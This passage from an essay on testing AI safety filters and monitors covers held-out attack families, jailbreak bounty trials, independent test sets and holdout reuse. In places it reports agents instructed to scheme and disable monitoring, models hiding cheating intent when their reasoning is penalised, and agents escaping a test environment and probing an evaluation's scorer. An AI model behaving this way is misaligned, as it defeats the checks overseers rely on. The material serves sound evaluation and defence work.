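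They also audited the training data for leakage, meaning test material that had ended up in it. A language model searched samples of the training conversations for the feature that defines each withheld kind. It usually found a match in less than 1% of them, and the researchers attribute most of these matches to the model's mistakes. They also checked that the withheld conversations couldn't be identified by simple features such as length. The underlying language models' original training data probably included descriptions of some of these failures, but Feng and colleagues argue that a filter learns what counts as unsafe mainly from its later training, and the low scores support this.

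The researchers also tried adding out-of-distribution detectors, which look for conversations unlike the training data whether or not they seem harmful. One measures how badly a language model trained on safe conversations predicts the text (its perplexity). Another measures how far the filter's internal activations are from their usual values:

√((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)).

Here h is the activations on the new conversation, μ is their average over safe training conversations, and Σ describes how they normally vary together. This is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where safe conversations seldom differ. The researchers added a multiple of the new score to the filter's own score. They chose the largest multiple that did not reduce recall on familiar harms, so the withheld kinds did not influence the choice.

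The table shows recall for filters based on Gemma 2 9B, with thresholds that flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations.

| Kind of failure | Filter alone | With distance | With distance and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harms (not withheld) | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
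| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven withheld | 31.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Feng and colleagues report that average recall rose from 39% to 45%, but those averages include the familiar harms. For the withheld kinds alone, recall rose from about 31% to 38% or 39%. Neither average shows that the filters almost always missed three kinds of failure. The filter alone caught less than 1% of the conversations with insecure code.

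The added detectors still look worthwhile. In tests with another family of models, the best combination built on a model with 1.5 billion parameters did at least as well as a plain filter about 20 times larger. But the detectors can also flag conversations that are unusual and harmless, as many unusual conversations are. When safe conversations were translated into Swahili, the filter alone flagged none of them, but the filter with the distance measure flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the data that define "usual" reduced this to 7.6% without lowering average recall. This fix needs few examples, but the developer has to know which harmless group to add.

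Training on more kinds of failure might be a simpler solution. To test this, the researchers trained a filter on the original data and six of the seven withheld kinds, then tested it on the seventh. They compared it with six separate filters, each trained on just one of the added kinds, and counted a failure as caught if any of the six caught it. The filter trained on all six kinds did much better on hidden tool use and scheming, but the results were similar for most of the others. The comparison slightly favors the separate filters, because six filters that each flag 1% of safe conversations could together flag up to 6%. Even so, a developer can't assume that a filter trained on varied failures will catch new kinds.

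### Paying people to break the filter

Anthropic has tested its harm filters against people who could see the results of each attempt and adapt. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes the first trial, for which the company received 800 applications and invited 405 people. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours. The 90% interval is wide, from 3,242 to 7,417 hours, because the estimate depends partly on their own reports. They tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single approach that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Participants knew how the system was built, learned which of their answers had passed, and for most of the trial could resubmit once. The top reward was $15,000, and the company paid $95,000 in total.

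Nobody succeeded, since none of the 113 reports had answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, though nine had answers to more than six. When the researchers required about as much detail as an unguarded model would give, no participant got answers to more than six questions across all their reports.

But the filter in this trial was the prototype, which refused too much ordinary traffic to be practical. The improved version refused far less and used a smaller underlying model. When the researchers tested a version of it on a sample of the prompts from the trial, fewer got through than with the prototype. The participants had written those prompts to beat the prototype, though, and never had a chance to adapt to its successor. The researchers acknowledge that the result may not be representative.

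In a public demonstration in February 2025, people could try to get past a chemical-weapons filter that Anthropic left unchanged for the whole week. According to the company's web page on *Constitutional Classifiers*, 339 people got past at least one of the eight questions, and together they spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The company points out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack in some ways, because an automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough and nobody investigated users who kept setting off the filter.

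*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports trials of four later filters, with rewards of up to $35,000. It counts an attack as high-risk if it gets answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's to more than five of eight questions and, in its table, as universal if it gets them to all eight.

| Filter | Queries from participants | High-risk attacks | Universal attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt version of the 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
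| Request and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| The same in two stages, cheap then accurate | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final system, with a probe as the first stage | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

This time people attacked the same system whose refusal rate Anthropic measured on real traffic, so one filter had both low refusals and resistance to attack. The final system also had the lowest rate of high-risk attacks, 0.005 per thousand queries against 0.019 for the rebuilt older design. But its rate is based on one attack, which is very little evidence. If the two filters were equally easy to beat and successes fell at random among the queries, the final system would do at least this well about 15% of the time.

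The absence of a universal jailbreak is also weaker evidence than it seems. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. In the public demonstration, people found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If the final system were as hard to beat as the demonstration's filter, participants would still have found none about 63% of the time. The comparison is rough because the two trials had different participants and questions.

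Anthropic also changed the rules between the second and third filters. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants the old ones to practise on, and shifted the rewards towards universal attacks. Most of these changes should have helped the attackers, which makes the later results more impressive. The new questions could have made the task easier or harder, since questions varied widely in difficulty. In the first trial, the easiest was answered in over 30 reports and the hardest in only four.

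### Methods nobody thought of

Held-out testing is limited to adversaries that someone has already thought of. The seven kinds of failure in MOOD were all known beforehand, and RAID uses published attack methods. A classifier may eventually fail against an adversary that its developers never imagined and so could not have withheld.

Paying outsiders to attack the system is the best test, because they bring their own ideas. In Anthropic's first trial, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer. Testing the classifier on withheld attacks would not have revealed this error, because it was outside the classifier.

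Outside testers still can't represent every adversary. Anthropic selected its first group partly for ethical judgement. Participants earned their reward once they got half the detail an unguarded model would give, so they had little reason to look for anything worse. Results for the two-stage filter also depended on who tested it. Nobody in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for it, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Anthropic wrote in its summary of the work that nobody had yet found one for the final system, but that may partly reflect who had tried.

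An adaptive adversary can discover weaknesses by trial and error, without a list of methods, as the one that Bukharin and colleagues trained against reward models did. But it can only search among the changes its designers allow. The adaptive adversary in the Bosch experiment could only make tiny alterations to a picture, so it could not have tried photographing a printout of it.

The developer also has to keep replacing the withheld families. Once a family has exposed a weakness and the developer has fixed it, that family has shaped the classifier and no longer counts as new. A public collection such as RAID has the same problem as soon as developers train on it. New questions, like the four that Anthropic introduced, prevent a filter from doing well only on the old ones, but they don't supply new methods of attack. The developer can instead test with methods that came to light after training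 ended, which nobody could have specifically prepared for. MOOD stays useful longer because anyone can train a new filter on its restricted set, but the result then applies to a way of training, not to the filter a company is using.

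## Testing on examples collected independently

Developers who withhold an adversary family still choose that family themselves, and the same people or models often label all the examples. An independent test corpus uses items collected another way and labeled by someone else. Classifiers usually score lower on such items, sometimes much lower.

### What independence requires

The test examples need to come from a different source than the training examples. New output from the same generator has the same telltale patterns, and output from a second generator given the same instructions may not be much better for testing.

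The two sets should also share no templates. If the training set contains hundreds of requests of the form "for a school project, explain how to make X", a test request with a new X is only partly new. A developer can check for shared templates by blanking out the names, numbers and subject words in both sets, then looking for test items that match a training item.

The labellers should not have worked on the training set or seen the classifier's outputs. They need the same written rules that were used for the training set, because otherwise the test partly measures disagreement about what counts as acceptable.

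Finally, collection should begin after the training data are fixed, so that no test item can end up in them. This applies to the training data for every part of the system, including the language or vision model underneath the classifier, as *Brought a Gun to a Knife Fight* also concluded.

Overlap raises a score in a predictable way. If a share d of the test items also appeared in training, and the classifier gets all of those right, its measured accuracy is

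d + (1 − d) × a,

where a is its accuracy on the new items. With d at 30% and a at 60%, the test shows 72%. (The figures are invented.)

### Building the corpus

The acceptable items should come from the setting where the classifier will be used, for example from a random sample of real requests that users have agreed to share. That sample will contain very few items to reject. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a sample of 10,000 will include about ten harmful ones.

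The developer therefore has to look for bad items elsewhere, in users' complaints, incident reports, attacks by outside testers and other organisations' collections. Each source favours certain items. Complaints, for example, include only what somebody noticed. If the developer records where each item came from, it can report recall separately for each source.

If acceptable and unacceptable items come from different sources, a classifier may be able to tell them apart by source alone. Keeping the acceptable items that each source produces, such as mistaken complaints and attacks that turned out to ask for nothing harmful, helps prevent this.

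Two people should label each item separately, with a third to settle disagreements. If the developer drops the disputed items, the test becomes easier than real use, so it is better to keep them and report the results for them as a group.

A test set needs enough attacks and enough harmless items to measure the error rate on each. InjecAgent, a public collection for testing whether AI agents can be hijacked, provided 992 attacks but only 16 harmless items for one recent evaluation. With 16 harmless items, one wrong rejection changes the false-reject rate by about six percentage points.

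### When real examples barely exist

For some target properties, such as the absence of scheming, there are almost no examples to collect. An AI agent schemes when it secretly pursues a goal its users would not want while appearing to cooperate. For *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) built a test set of 7,500 records of agents at work by provoking scheming in working computer environments.

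The agents ran on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each had an ordinary task, such as scheduling a meeting from a set of emails. To produce scheming, the researchers also gave the agent a secret harmful task in some runs, then removed that instruction from the record. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful task. If the task was to disable a monitoring function, for instance, the program ran the function to see whether it still worked. The researchers labelled a run "scheming" only if the check showed that the agent had succeeded, and they discarded the secret-task runs in which it had failed, about 49% of them. Half of the final records show scheming.

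These labels are better than labels by construction because they depend on what happened in the environment, not on a model's opinion. But the agents schemed because someone told them to, so the records have the same weakness that instructed lies have as examples of dishonesty. Storf and colleagues call the records "semi-realistic" for this reason. They also discarded the failed attempts, so they can't say how well a monitor would detect those.

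Sometimes a source contains bad examples but no matching good ones. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, studied detectors of instructions that an attacker hides in material an agent reads, such as an email. One of their sources, a competition to attack a simulated email assistant, had published only the attacks. Kawasaki and Lee had a language model rewrite 272 of the attack emails without the hidden instruction, so that each had a harmless counterpart on the same subject.

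However, a model rewrote every harmless email and none of the attacks, so traces of rewriting could reveal the label. Kawasaki and Lee trained a classifier on the internal activations of language models. Its AUROC averaged 0.99 on new email pairs but only 0.54 to 0.59 on three other collections, where guessing would score 0.5. The rewriting could explain this drop, but the same classifier also transferred badly after training on other data, so there may be another cause. Having the model rewrite the attacks too, while keeping the hidden instruction, would have removed the doubt. Kawasaki and Lee warn against treating the emails as a realistic sample.

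The easiest option is to have a language model write the whole test. Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026), in *GuardNet*, did this for a 50-item test of their company's attack detector, because real labelled examples were scarce, unbalanced and often under restrictive licences. They acknowledge that the model may have reproduced attacks that were already public. Such a test isn't independent, but it can guide early design decisions.

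### How far scores fall

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten openly available harm filters on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones written for the study. All ten did worse on the new prompts. Accuracy fell most for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, from 91.0% to 33.8%.

The table gives five of the filters. The last row is a calculation from the mix of prompts in each set.

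| Filter | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | −57.2 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | −45.6 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | −37.9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | −26.2 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | −6.5 |
| A program that rejects everything | about 62% | about 93% | about +32 |

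These accuracies are hard to compare because, as the last row shows, about 38% of the public prompts were harmless, against 7% of the new ones. A filter that accepts most prompts will therefore score lower on the new set even if it catches the same share of harmful prompts in both. This accounts for nearly all of LlamaGuard-3-8B's drop in accuracy. Young's figures imply that it caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and roughly 19% of the harmful new ones.

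The mix of harmful and harmless prompts does not explain Qwen3Guard's result. It judged 49 of the 145 new prompts correctly. Only ten of the 145 were harmless, so it caught between 39 and 49 of the 135 harmful ones, compared with about nine in ten on the public set. The new set is small, so Young puts the margin of error at about eight points, much less than the 57-point fall from the public set.

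The cause of the fall is less certain. Qwen3Guard may have been trained on the public prompts, but Young says the results cannot prove this. The new prompts were also harder, because most had their purpose hidden behind a business or research setting, whereas many of the public ones were open requests for something harmful. When writing the new prompts, Young had in mind attacks that seemed likely to work.

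Some of the labels are debatable too. In one new prompt, a person claiming to work for a vendor asks how to access the vendor database. Young counts this as an attack, and a security officer might agree, but a filter whose rules cover only dangerous content could be right to accept it. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely with each other, but that shows only that they read Young's rules the same way.

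Young recommends judging filters mainly by how little their scores drop on new prompts, and singles out Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B for its small drop. I would not follow that advice as it stands, because random guessing would show no drop either, and this filter was right only about half the time on both the old and new prompts. Recall and the false-reject rate on the new prompts are more useful than the size of the drop.

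Neves and colleagues tested protectai-v2, a widely used attack detector, on their 50 generated items, some of which overlapped with public data, and it had an F1 score of 1.000. On 200 requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection that they believe the detector had not seen, it caught none of the harmful requests and scored 0.000. They interpret the drop as evidence of memorisation.

The evidence is suggestive at best, because fifty items are very few and the company was comparing a rival's product with its own. The two sets may also test different properties. The generated items were attempts to hijack or jailbreak a model, while JailbreakBench's are requests for harmful things, and a detector built to catch hijacking might be right to accept a plain request. The detector's AUROC on the 200 requests was 0.600, so its scores still contained a little information that the F1 of zero does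 not show.

The F1 of the company's own detector fell from 0.92 to 0.714. Rejecting everything gives an F1 of 0.667 on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, so 0.714 is barely an improvement. Even that score used the threshold that worked best on the 200 requests, and at that threshold the detector wrongly rejected 53% of the harmless ones.

Kawasaki and Lee's main experiment gives a clearer account of why a detector fails. They tested Attention Tracker, a method from 2025 that looks at how a language model divides its attention between the user's instruction and the material it is reading. Each of the model's attention heads, the components that decide which earlier words to draw on, gets a focus score:

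attention to the instruction ÷ (attention to the instruction + attention to the material).

The method uses synthetic examples to pick the heads whose focus drops sharply during an attack. It averages their scores on a new item and flags the item if the average is low. Its developers claimed that the chosen heads would work on any dataset.

The method's AUROC, averaged over five language models, was 0.97 on a collection of short prompts but 0.57 on AgentDojo, where the attacks sit inside the long, structured output of an agent's tools. On two other agent collections it was 0.72 and 0.89. The exact AgentDojo average means little because it comes from only 51 items and the results for individual models ranged from 0.39 to 0.83.

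The short prompts were independent test data, since the method had learned only from synthetic examples. A developer who tested only on them would have seen a score of 0.97 and still misjudged how well the method worked on agents. Test items have to resemble the intended use as well as be collected independently.

Retraining on AgentDojo examples raised Attention Tracker's score only to 0.62. Kawasaki and Lee's variant, which weights every head by how well it separates attacks from harmless items, reached 0.94 after the same retraining. In the one model they examined closely, about 42% of the heads attended *more* to the instruction during AgentDojo attacks. Attention Tracker discards such heads by design, so it could not use what the new examples showed about them.

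### Monitors that did transfer

Storf and colleagues had a better result with their 7,500 agent records. Their monitors were general-purpose language models, each given a written prompt to rate how suspicious a record was from 1 to 10. The researchers chose the prompts using 2,000 synthetic records from two generators. One generator used a single model to write the whole record and revise it until another model judged it realistic. The other used one model to play the agent and another to play its computer environment.

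The researchers tried 15 prompts on three models and kept the best combination for each generator. They scored monitors by partial AUROC, here the average recall over false-alarm rates from 0% to 20%. A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.1, and a perfect one scores 1. The two monitors scored 0.853 and 0.866 on the outside records, so their gains from synthetic records transferred.

The researchers had people refine the best prompts further and also used automatic optimisers, but test scores generally stayed level or fell as the prompts adapted to quirks of the synthetic records. Only human refinement on records from the single-model generator brought a significant gain. In a smaller trial with an open model, retraining the model did no better than picking a good prompt.

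Tuning on more realistic data didn't raise the best score either. A monitor tuned on 1,000 records from the test environments, none of which were used in the test itself, reached 0.81. That experiment involved less tuning and covered only some of the environments, but it suggests that the synthetic records were not the main obstacle to a higher score.

These monitors probably transferred because they had little opportunity to learn tells. Choosing among 45 combinations of prompt and model leaves the monitor to judge mostly from what the model already knew. The test also had more in common with the training records than its size suggests. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the records for one of the generators, served as one of the three agents in the test and was one of the three candidate monitors. In both sets, the scheming came from an instruction.

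### What a balanced test hides

A false-alarm rate of 20% would be unworkable for something as rare as scheming, and even 1% may be too high. Suppose a classifier examines 1,000,000 items, of which 1,000 should be rejected. It catches 90% of those and wrongly rejects 1% of the rest. The table compares this with a balanced test of the same size. (The figures are invented.)

| | Real use | Balanced test |
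|---|---|---|
| Items that should be rejected | 1,000 | 500,000 |
| Rightly rejected | 900 | 450,000 |
| Wrongly rejected | 9,990 | 5,000 |
| Share of rejections that are right | 8.3% | 98.9% |

The classifier is equally good in both columns. A reviewer who had seen only the balanced test would expect about one in 90 rejections to be mistaken, but in real use 11 out of 12 would be.

The false-reject rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of the rejections in real use to be right. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3,300 acceptable items with no wrong rejections, by the zero-failure bound from the previous section. The corpus therefore needs far more acceptable items than bad ones, and the acceptable items should be a random sample of ordinary use.

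Once the classifier is in service, the developer can measure precision directly by having people label a random sample of its rejections. In this example, about 17 of 200 sampled rejections would be correct. Recall is much harder to measure this way because the 100 missed items are scattered among 989,110 accepted ones, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain about one. Checking the items that only just passed will find more, but it will miss those the classifier accepted with high confidence. Any estimate of recall will therefore depend heavily on the bad items the developer collected independently.

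### How a test set loses its independence

Even a private test set can give the classifier an unfair advantage. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) sort the ways this happens into five types, according to which remedy fails against each.

| Type | What gave the answers away | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test items themselves, even if reworded or translated | Keep the items out of training |
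| Derivative | The material from which someone wrote the items | Control the sources, or write items that combine several |
| Temporal | Later events that settled the question | Use questions still open when training ended |
| Distributional | Many similar items built on the same pattern | Change names, numbers and irrelevant details, then compare scores |
| Acquired | Something the system found during the test | Isolate the system and review what it did |

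The remedy in each row may not remove the type of contamination in the next row, and keeping the test private removes only the direct type. Suppose a developer tests a verifier on private items adapted from the worked solutions in a textbook. If the underlying model was trained on the textbook, the verifier may detect, without checking the reasoning, that a solution differs from the printed one. Knowledge of the subject contaminates the test only when it lets the verifier reach the right verdict without the ability the test is meant to measure.

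The acquired type matters for a classifier that can search the web or run programs, because it may find the marked answers. Isolating the classifier does not fully solve this. Angulo and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which AI models under evaluation broke out of their test environment, though accounts differ on whether they reached an answer key.

Developers rarely report on all five types. Two outside coders applied the scheme to system cards, benchmark papers and third-party evaluations, and none of the 38 documents in the final count addressed all five. The coders often disagreed about whether the acquired type applied at all, and nobody has yet tried the scheme on a broad collection of known cases. The scheme is useful as a checklist, but completing it does not prove that a test is clean.

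Test sets also become less reliable over time, because attackers change their methods, users ask about new things, and old items end up in training data. Some of Young's public jailbreaks dated from 2022 and 2023, so later filters could have been trained on them.

Suppose a classifier catches 95% of last year's bad items and 80% of this quarter's. Either the new items are harder or the old ones have leaked into its training data. To find out which, the developer can run an older classifier whose training ended before anyone collected either set. If it also does worse on the new items, they are probably harder. If it does equally well on both, leakage is the more likely explanation.

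Angulo and colleagues recommend publishing the procedure that generates a test, so that anyone can produce new items. This works less well for the classifiers discussed here, because their developers could use the same procedure to make training data, which would then share its templates with the new test items.

### Adversaries who know what the corpus lacks

An adversary can also exploit gaps in a reference collection. The clearest case comes from systems that learned to recognise computer worms, such as Polygraph, where the adversary wants acceptable items rejected. Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, named this tactic an "allergy attack", in which the adversary leads a system to produce a filter that blocks normal traffic.

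As a simple defence, some researchers suggested checking each new filter against a corpus of normal traffic and discarding any filter that would block it. A year later, in *Advanced Allergy Attacks*, Chung and Mok (2007) devised two attacks that this check could not stop, provided that normal traffic had certain characteristics, which they say are common in practice. In experiments with Polygraph and a similar system called Hamsa, the attacks would have blocked between 10% and 100% of requests to the websites of CNN, Amazon and Google.

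A test corpus can miss a filter's errors on examples that don't exist yet. A news site publishes pages every day at new addresses. A filter that blocks tomorrow's addresses will pass a check against any collection made today, and an adversary who can predict those addresses doesn't need to see the collection. Tests of harm filters have a similar weakness. If a new medicine comes into use next month, no existing corpus contains patients' ordinary questions about it, so a filter that has learned to reject the name will pass every test until those questions are added to the corpus.

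## Keeping the tests sealed and deciding whether the classifier is good enough

An independent test corpus is expensive to collect, so developers want to use it more than once. Each use makes it a little less reliable, even if no test item gets into the training set, because developers keep the versions of the classifier that scored well, and some of those scored well by luck.

### Picking the highest score

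Suppose a developer trains 20 classifiers and compares them on the same 200 test items. Each classifier is truly 80% accurate, so there is nothing to choose between them. (The figures in this section are invented unless they come from a named source.) Chance alone spreads their scores, with a standard deviation of

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200) ≈ 2.8 percentage points.

The highest of 20 independent scores is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the true value, so the winner is expected to score about 85% and then drop back to 80% on new items.

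| Classifiers compared | Expected best score on 200 items | Expected best score on 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 83% | 81% |
| 20 | 85% | 82% |
| 100 | 87% | 83% |

The calculation assumes that the classifiers make their mistakes independently. Versions of one classifier usually share many mistakes, which makes the gap smaller.

The damage can be much worse when the developer uses the scores to build the next version. Someone who knows nothing about the items could submit 201 lists of coin-flip verdicts on the 200 test items. The best list would score about 60%. If they reversed every list that scored below 50% and then decided each item by a majority vote of all the lists, the vote would be right on about 79% of the test items but only half of any new ones. A developer who keeps every small change that raises the test score is unintentionally doing something similar.

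The simplest precaution is to use one set of items to choose among versions of the classifier and a second set to measure the chosen version once. If the developer goes back to improve the classifier after seeing that result, the second set also starts to become a less reliable test.

### The reusable holdout

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork and colleagues describe a way to ask a test set many questions while learning little about its items. Their procedure, Thresholdout, gives the developer full access to a training set but puts a program in front of the holdout set, the items kept back for testing. The developer might ask how accurate version 7 is. The program calculates the answer on both sets and compares the gap between them,

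|holdout average − training average|,

with a threshold T, after adding some random noise to the comparison. If the gap is below the threshold, the program returns the training average. Otherwise it returns the holdout average with noise added, and deducts one from a budget B. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

With a threshold of three points, if a version scores 95% in training and 94% on the holdout, the developer sees 95% and learns only that the two scores are close. If a version scores 99% in training and 88% on the holdout, the developer sees a figure near 88% and learns that the version has overfitted, meaning it has learned quirks of the training set. Only answers of this second kind, which reveal overfitting, use up the budget.

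The noise limits how much the answers can depend on any single test item. Dwork and colleagues prove that replacing one item can change the probability of any set of answers by a factor of at most

e^(2B ÷ σn),

where n is the number of holdout items and σ sets the amount of noise. This is a form of differential privacy, a guarantee first developed to protect people whose records are in a database. With 10,000 items, a budget of ten and noise of about one percentage point, the factor is 1.22, so no item has much influence. With 200 items, the factor is about 22,000, which is no protection at all. A developer with 200 items could restore the 1.22 by accepting noise of about five points and a budget of one. The method is therefore of little use for the small, carefully labelled corpora that developers of harm filters often have.

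*The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of bad hypotheses the reusable holdout can handle grows only with the square of the holdout's size. The paper proposes an alternative that releases only yes-or-no answers, which reveal less than scores do.

A yes-or-no test still needs a limit on the number of attempts. If an inadequate classifier has a 5% chance of passing by luck and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one attempt passes is 14% after three attempts and 64% after twenty.

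The theory's general aim is to bound how much the answers reveal about the test data. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) discusses several ways to measure this, including differential privacy, the length of the record of answers and the information the output shares with the data.

Thresholdout's guarantee holds even if the developer chooses questions to try to defeat it. But it assumes that the classifier's future inputs come from the same source as the holdout, and an adaptive adversary breaks this assumption. Once a spammer finds a wording that gets through, that wording becomes common in real traffic, and an estimate that was accurate for last month's traffic no longer helps. The guarantee also covers only averages, while an adversary may need just one false accept. Finally, the budget tracks only information that leaks through the program, so it stays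 the same if an engineer reads the failed test items and describes them to a colleague who writes prompts for the generator.

Classifiers nearly always score lower on an independently collected corpus than on their synthetic training data, so the gap would exceed the threshold on almost every question and use up the budget. The developer can avoid this by splitting the corpus at random, leaving one half open for comparison and making the other accessible only through the program.

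### Training against a detector or validating with it

Developers can train a model so that a classifier accepts it, or they can finish training first and discard the model if the classifier rejects it. MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, argues that training for acceptance destroys the value of the classifier's verdict, while checking only after training preserves much of it. A misalignment detector is a classifier that should accept only aligned models, those that pursue the goals their developers intended.

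In MacDermott's example, developers have a list of ideas for training an aligned model, but an idea chosen at random produces a misaligned one 90% of the time. The detector accepts 90% of aligned models and rejects 90% of misaligned ones. However, a small change to a rejected misaligned model is enough to make the detector accept it.

First, the developers train the model with a penalty for failing the test. The easiest way for a misaligned model to avoid the penalty is to change slightly and stay misaligned. MacDermott guesses that a model that passes is then aligned only about 10% of the time, the same as if there had been no test. This guess relies on a judgement about how training would go and does not follow from the numbers alone.

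Next, the developers leave the test until the end. They throw away any model that fails and try another idea at random until one passes. Of 1,000 models trained this way, 100 would be aligned, and 90 of those would pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, 90 would also pass. Half of the models that pass are aligned, which is what Bayes' rule gives:

(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%.

In this example, a model that passes on the fiftieth attempt is as likely to be aligned as one that passes on the first, because every attempt is a fresh draw from the same list. Retrying until a model passes therefore doesn't make a pass weaker evidence of alignment. This assumes that the attempts are independent, that the detector's error rates stay the same, and that the developers don't use what they learn from a failure to shape the next attempt.

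Real attempts meet none of these conditions fully. A commenter on the post noted that the ideas may work or fail together, since alignment may turn out easy or hard. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea on the list works and a 90% chance that none does. The detector still judges each model separately, with the same error rates.

| Attempts allowed | Chance that a passing model is aligned, independent ideas | Chance that a passing model is aligned, ideas that all work or all fail |
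|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 29% |
| 10 | 50% | 15% |
| No limit | 50% | 10% |

Even if none of the ideas works, enough attempts will produce a misaligned model that passes by luck. With no limit on attempts, a pass is no evidence that the model is aligned. A developer who reports a pass should therefore report how many attempts came before it.

The test also weakens if developers study what the detector flagged and change their next attempt to avoid it, because a larger share of misaligned models will then pass. If that share rose from 10% to 50%, a passing model would be aligned only 17% of the time, even with independent ideas. MacDermott concedes that developers normally use validation scores to choose what to try next, and that they can overfit to a validation set, but he says this is much less of a problem in practice than training directly on the score. That is plausible,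 because a handful of scores carries far less information than millions of training steps.

The value of the test also depends on how good the detector is. If only 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has only a 2% chance of being aligned. The post's discussion suggests combining several independent detectors. Two detectors like the one in the example would raise the 50% to 90% if their errors were independent, but that is unlikely if they were trained on examples from the same generator.

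*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, rejects a strict division between training and validation measures. Ordinary training objectives already include many imperfect signs of alignment, and the reply argues that some are better used in training and others held in reserve. This is reasonable, but the developer still has to choose in advance which detectors to hold back, because a detector that has shaped the model can no longer independently check it.

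OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) provides some direct evidence for the first half of MacDermott's argument. Researchers used one language model to read another's chain of thought and flag plans to cheat. When they penalised the second model for such thoughts in training, it learned to hide its intent, and most of the misbehaviour continued. The monitor had been useful because nobody had trained the second model to satisfy it, much as a reward model is most reliable before a language model has learned to exploit it.

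### Who may see what

A test stays sealed only if the people and models that could act on it can't see it. The table shows one workable way to divide access. "Item scores" are the classifier's scores on individual items, which reveal much more than an average score does.

| Role | Written rules | Generator's prompts and output | Item scores | Sealed tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running the generator | Yes | Yes | No | No |
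| Training the classifier | Yes | Yes | On training and validation items | No |
| Searching for failures | Yes | No | On their own attacks | No |
| Labelling the tests | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Keeping the tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deciding on release | Yes | On request | No | Results only |

Everyone gets the written rules. The keeper of the tests also needs to see the training data to find overlaps, but must send back only the agreed results. Searchers need to see how the classifier scores their attacks, so their attacks belong in the training set and can't serve as a final test. In a small team, one person may have to fill several of these roles. Keeping the tests is the best role to give an outsider.

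The same division applies to models. *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) describes a system in which language models write test questions, answer them and mark the answers. A model's judges must come from a different vendor, which prevents them from favouring their own family. But the models take turns in all three roles, and the system gives less weight to judges that disagree with the rest, so it could not detect a mistake that most judges share.

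Developers should also reserve separate data for each decision. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) built a verifier that rejects pictures altered to fool an image classifier. They divided their training data into four parts: 20% to find the internal patterns that guided how they made hard examples, 50% to train the verifier, 15% to choose the best version and 15% to set the threshold. They kept the official test set for the end. They set the threshold to reject 5% of unaltered pictures, and the verifier rejected between 5.1% and 5.6% of them on the three test sets. A threshold set on the pictures used to train the verifier would probably have missed the 5% target by more.

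OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, sets out initial guidelines for reinforcement learning, including one that is a current example of separated roles. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, this guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see the model's chain of thought. A grader that saw it could reward reasoning for looking innocent, and the company could then no longer rely on the chain of thought as evidence of what the model was doing.

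The rule is hard to keep. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI reported that some graders had seen chains of thought by accident. The evidence made OpenAI less concerned about these incidents, but it still expects that enough training pressure on chains of thought would make them harder to monitor. Redwood Research mostly agreed with the analysis in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. A developer should therefore check the logs to see what each grader received, instead of relying on the rule.

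Like the test items, the scoring method needs protection. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report by the evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face during an OpenAI evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

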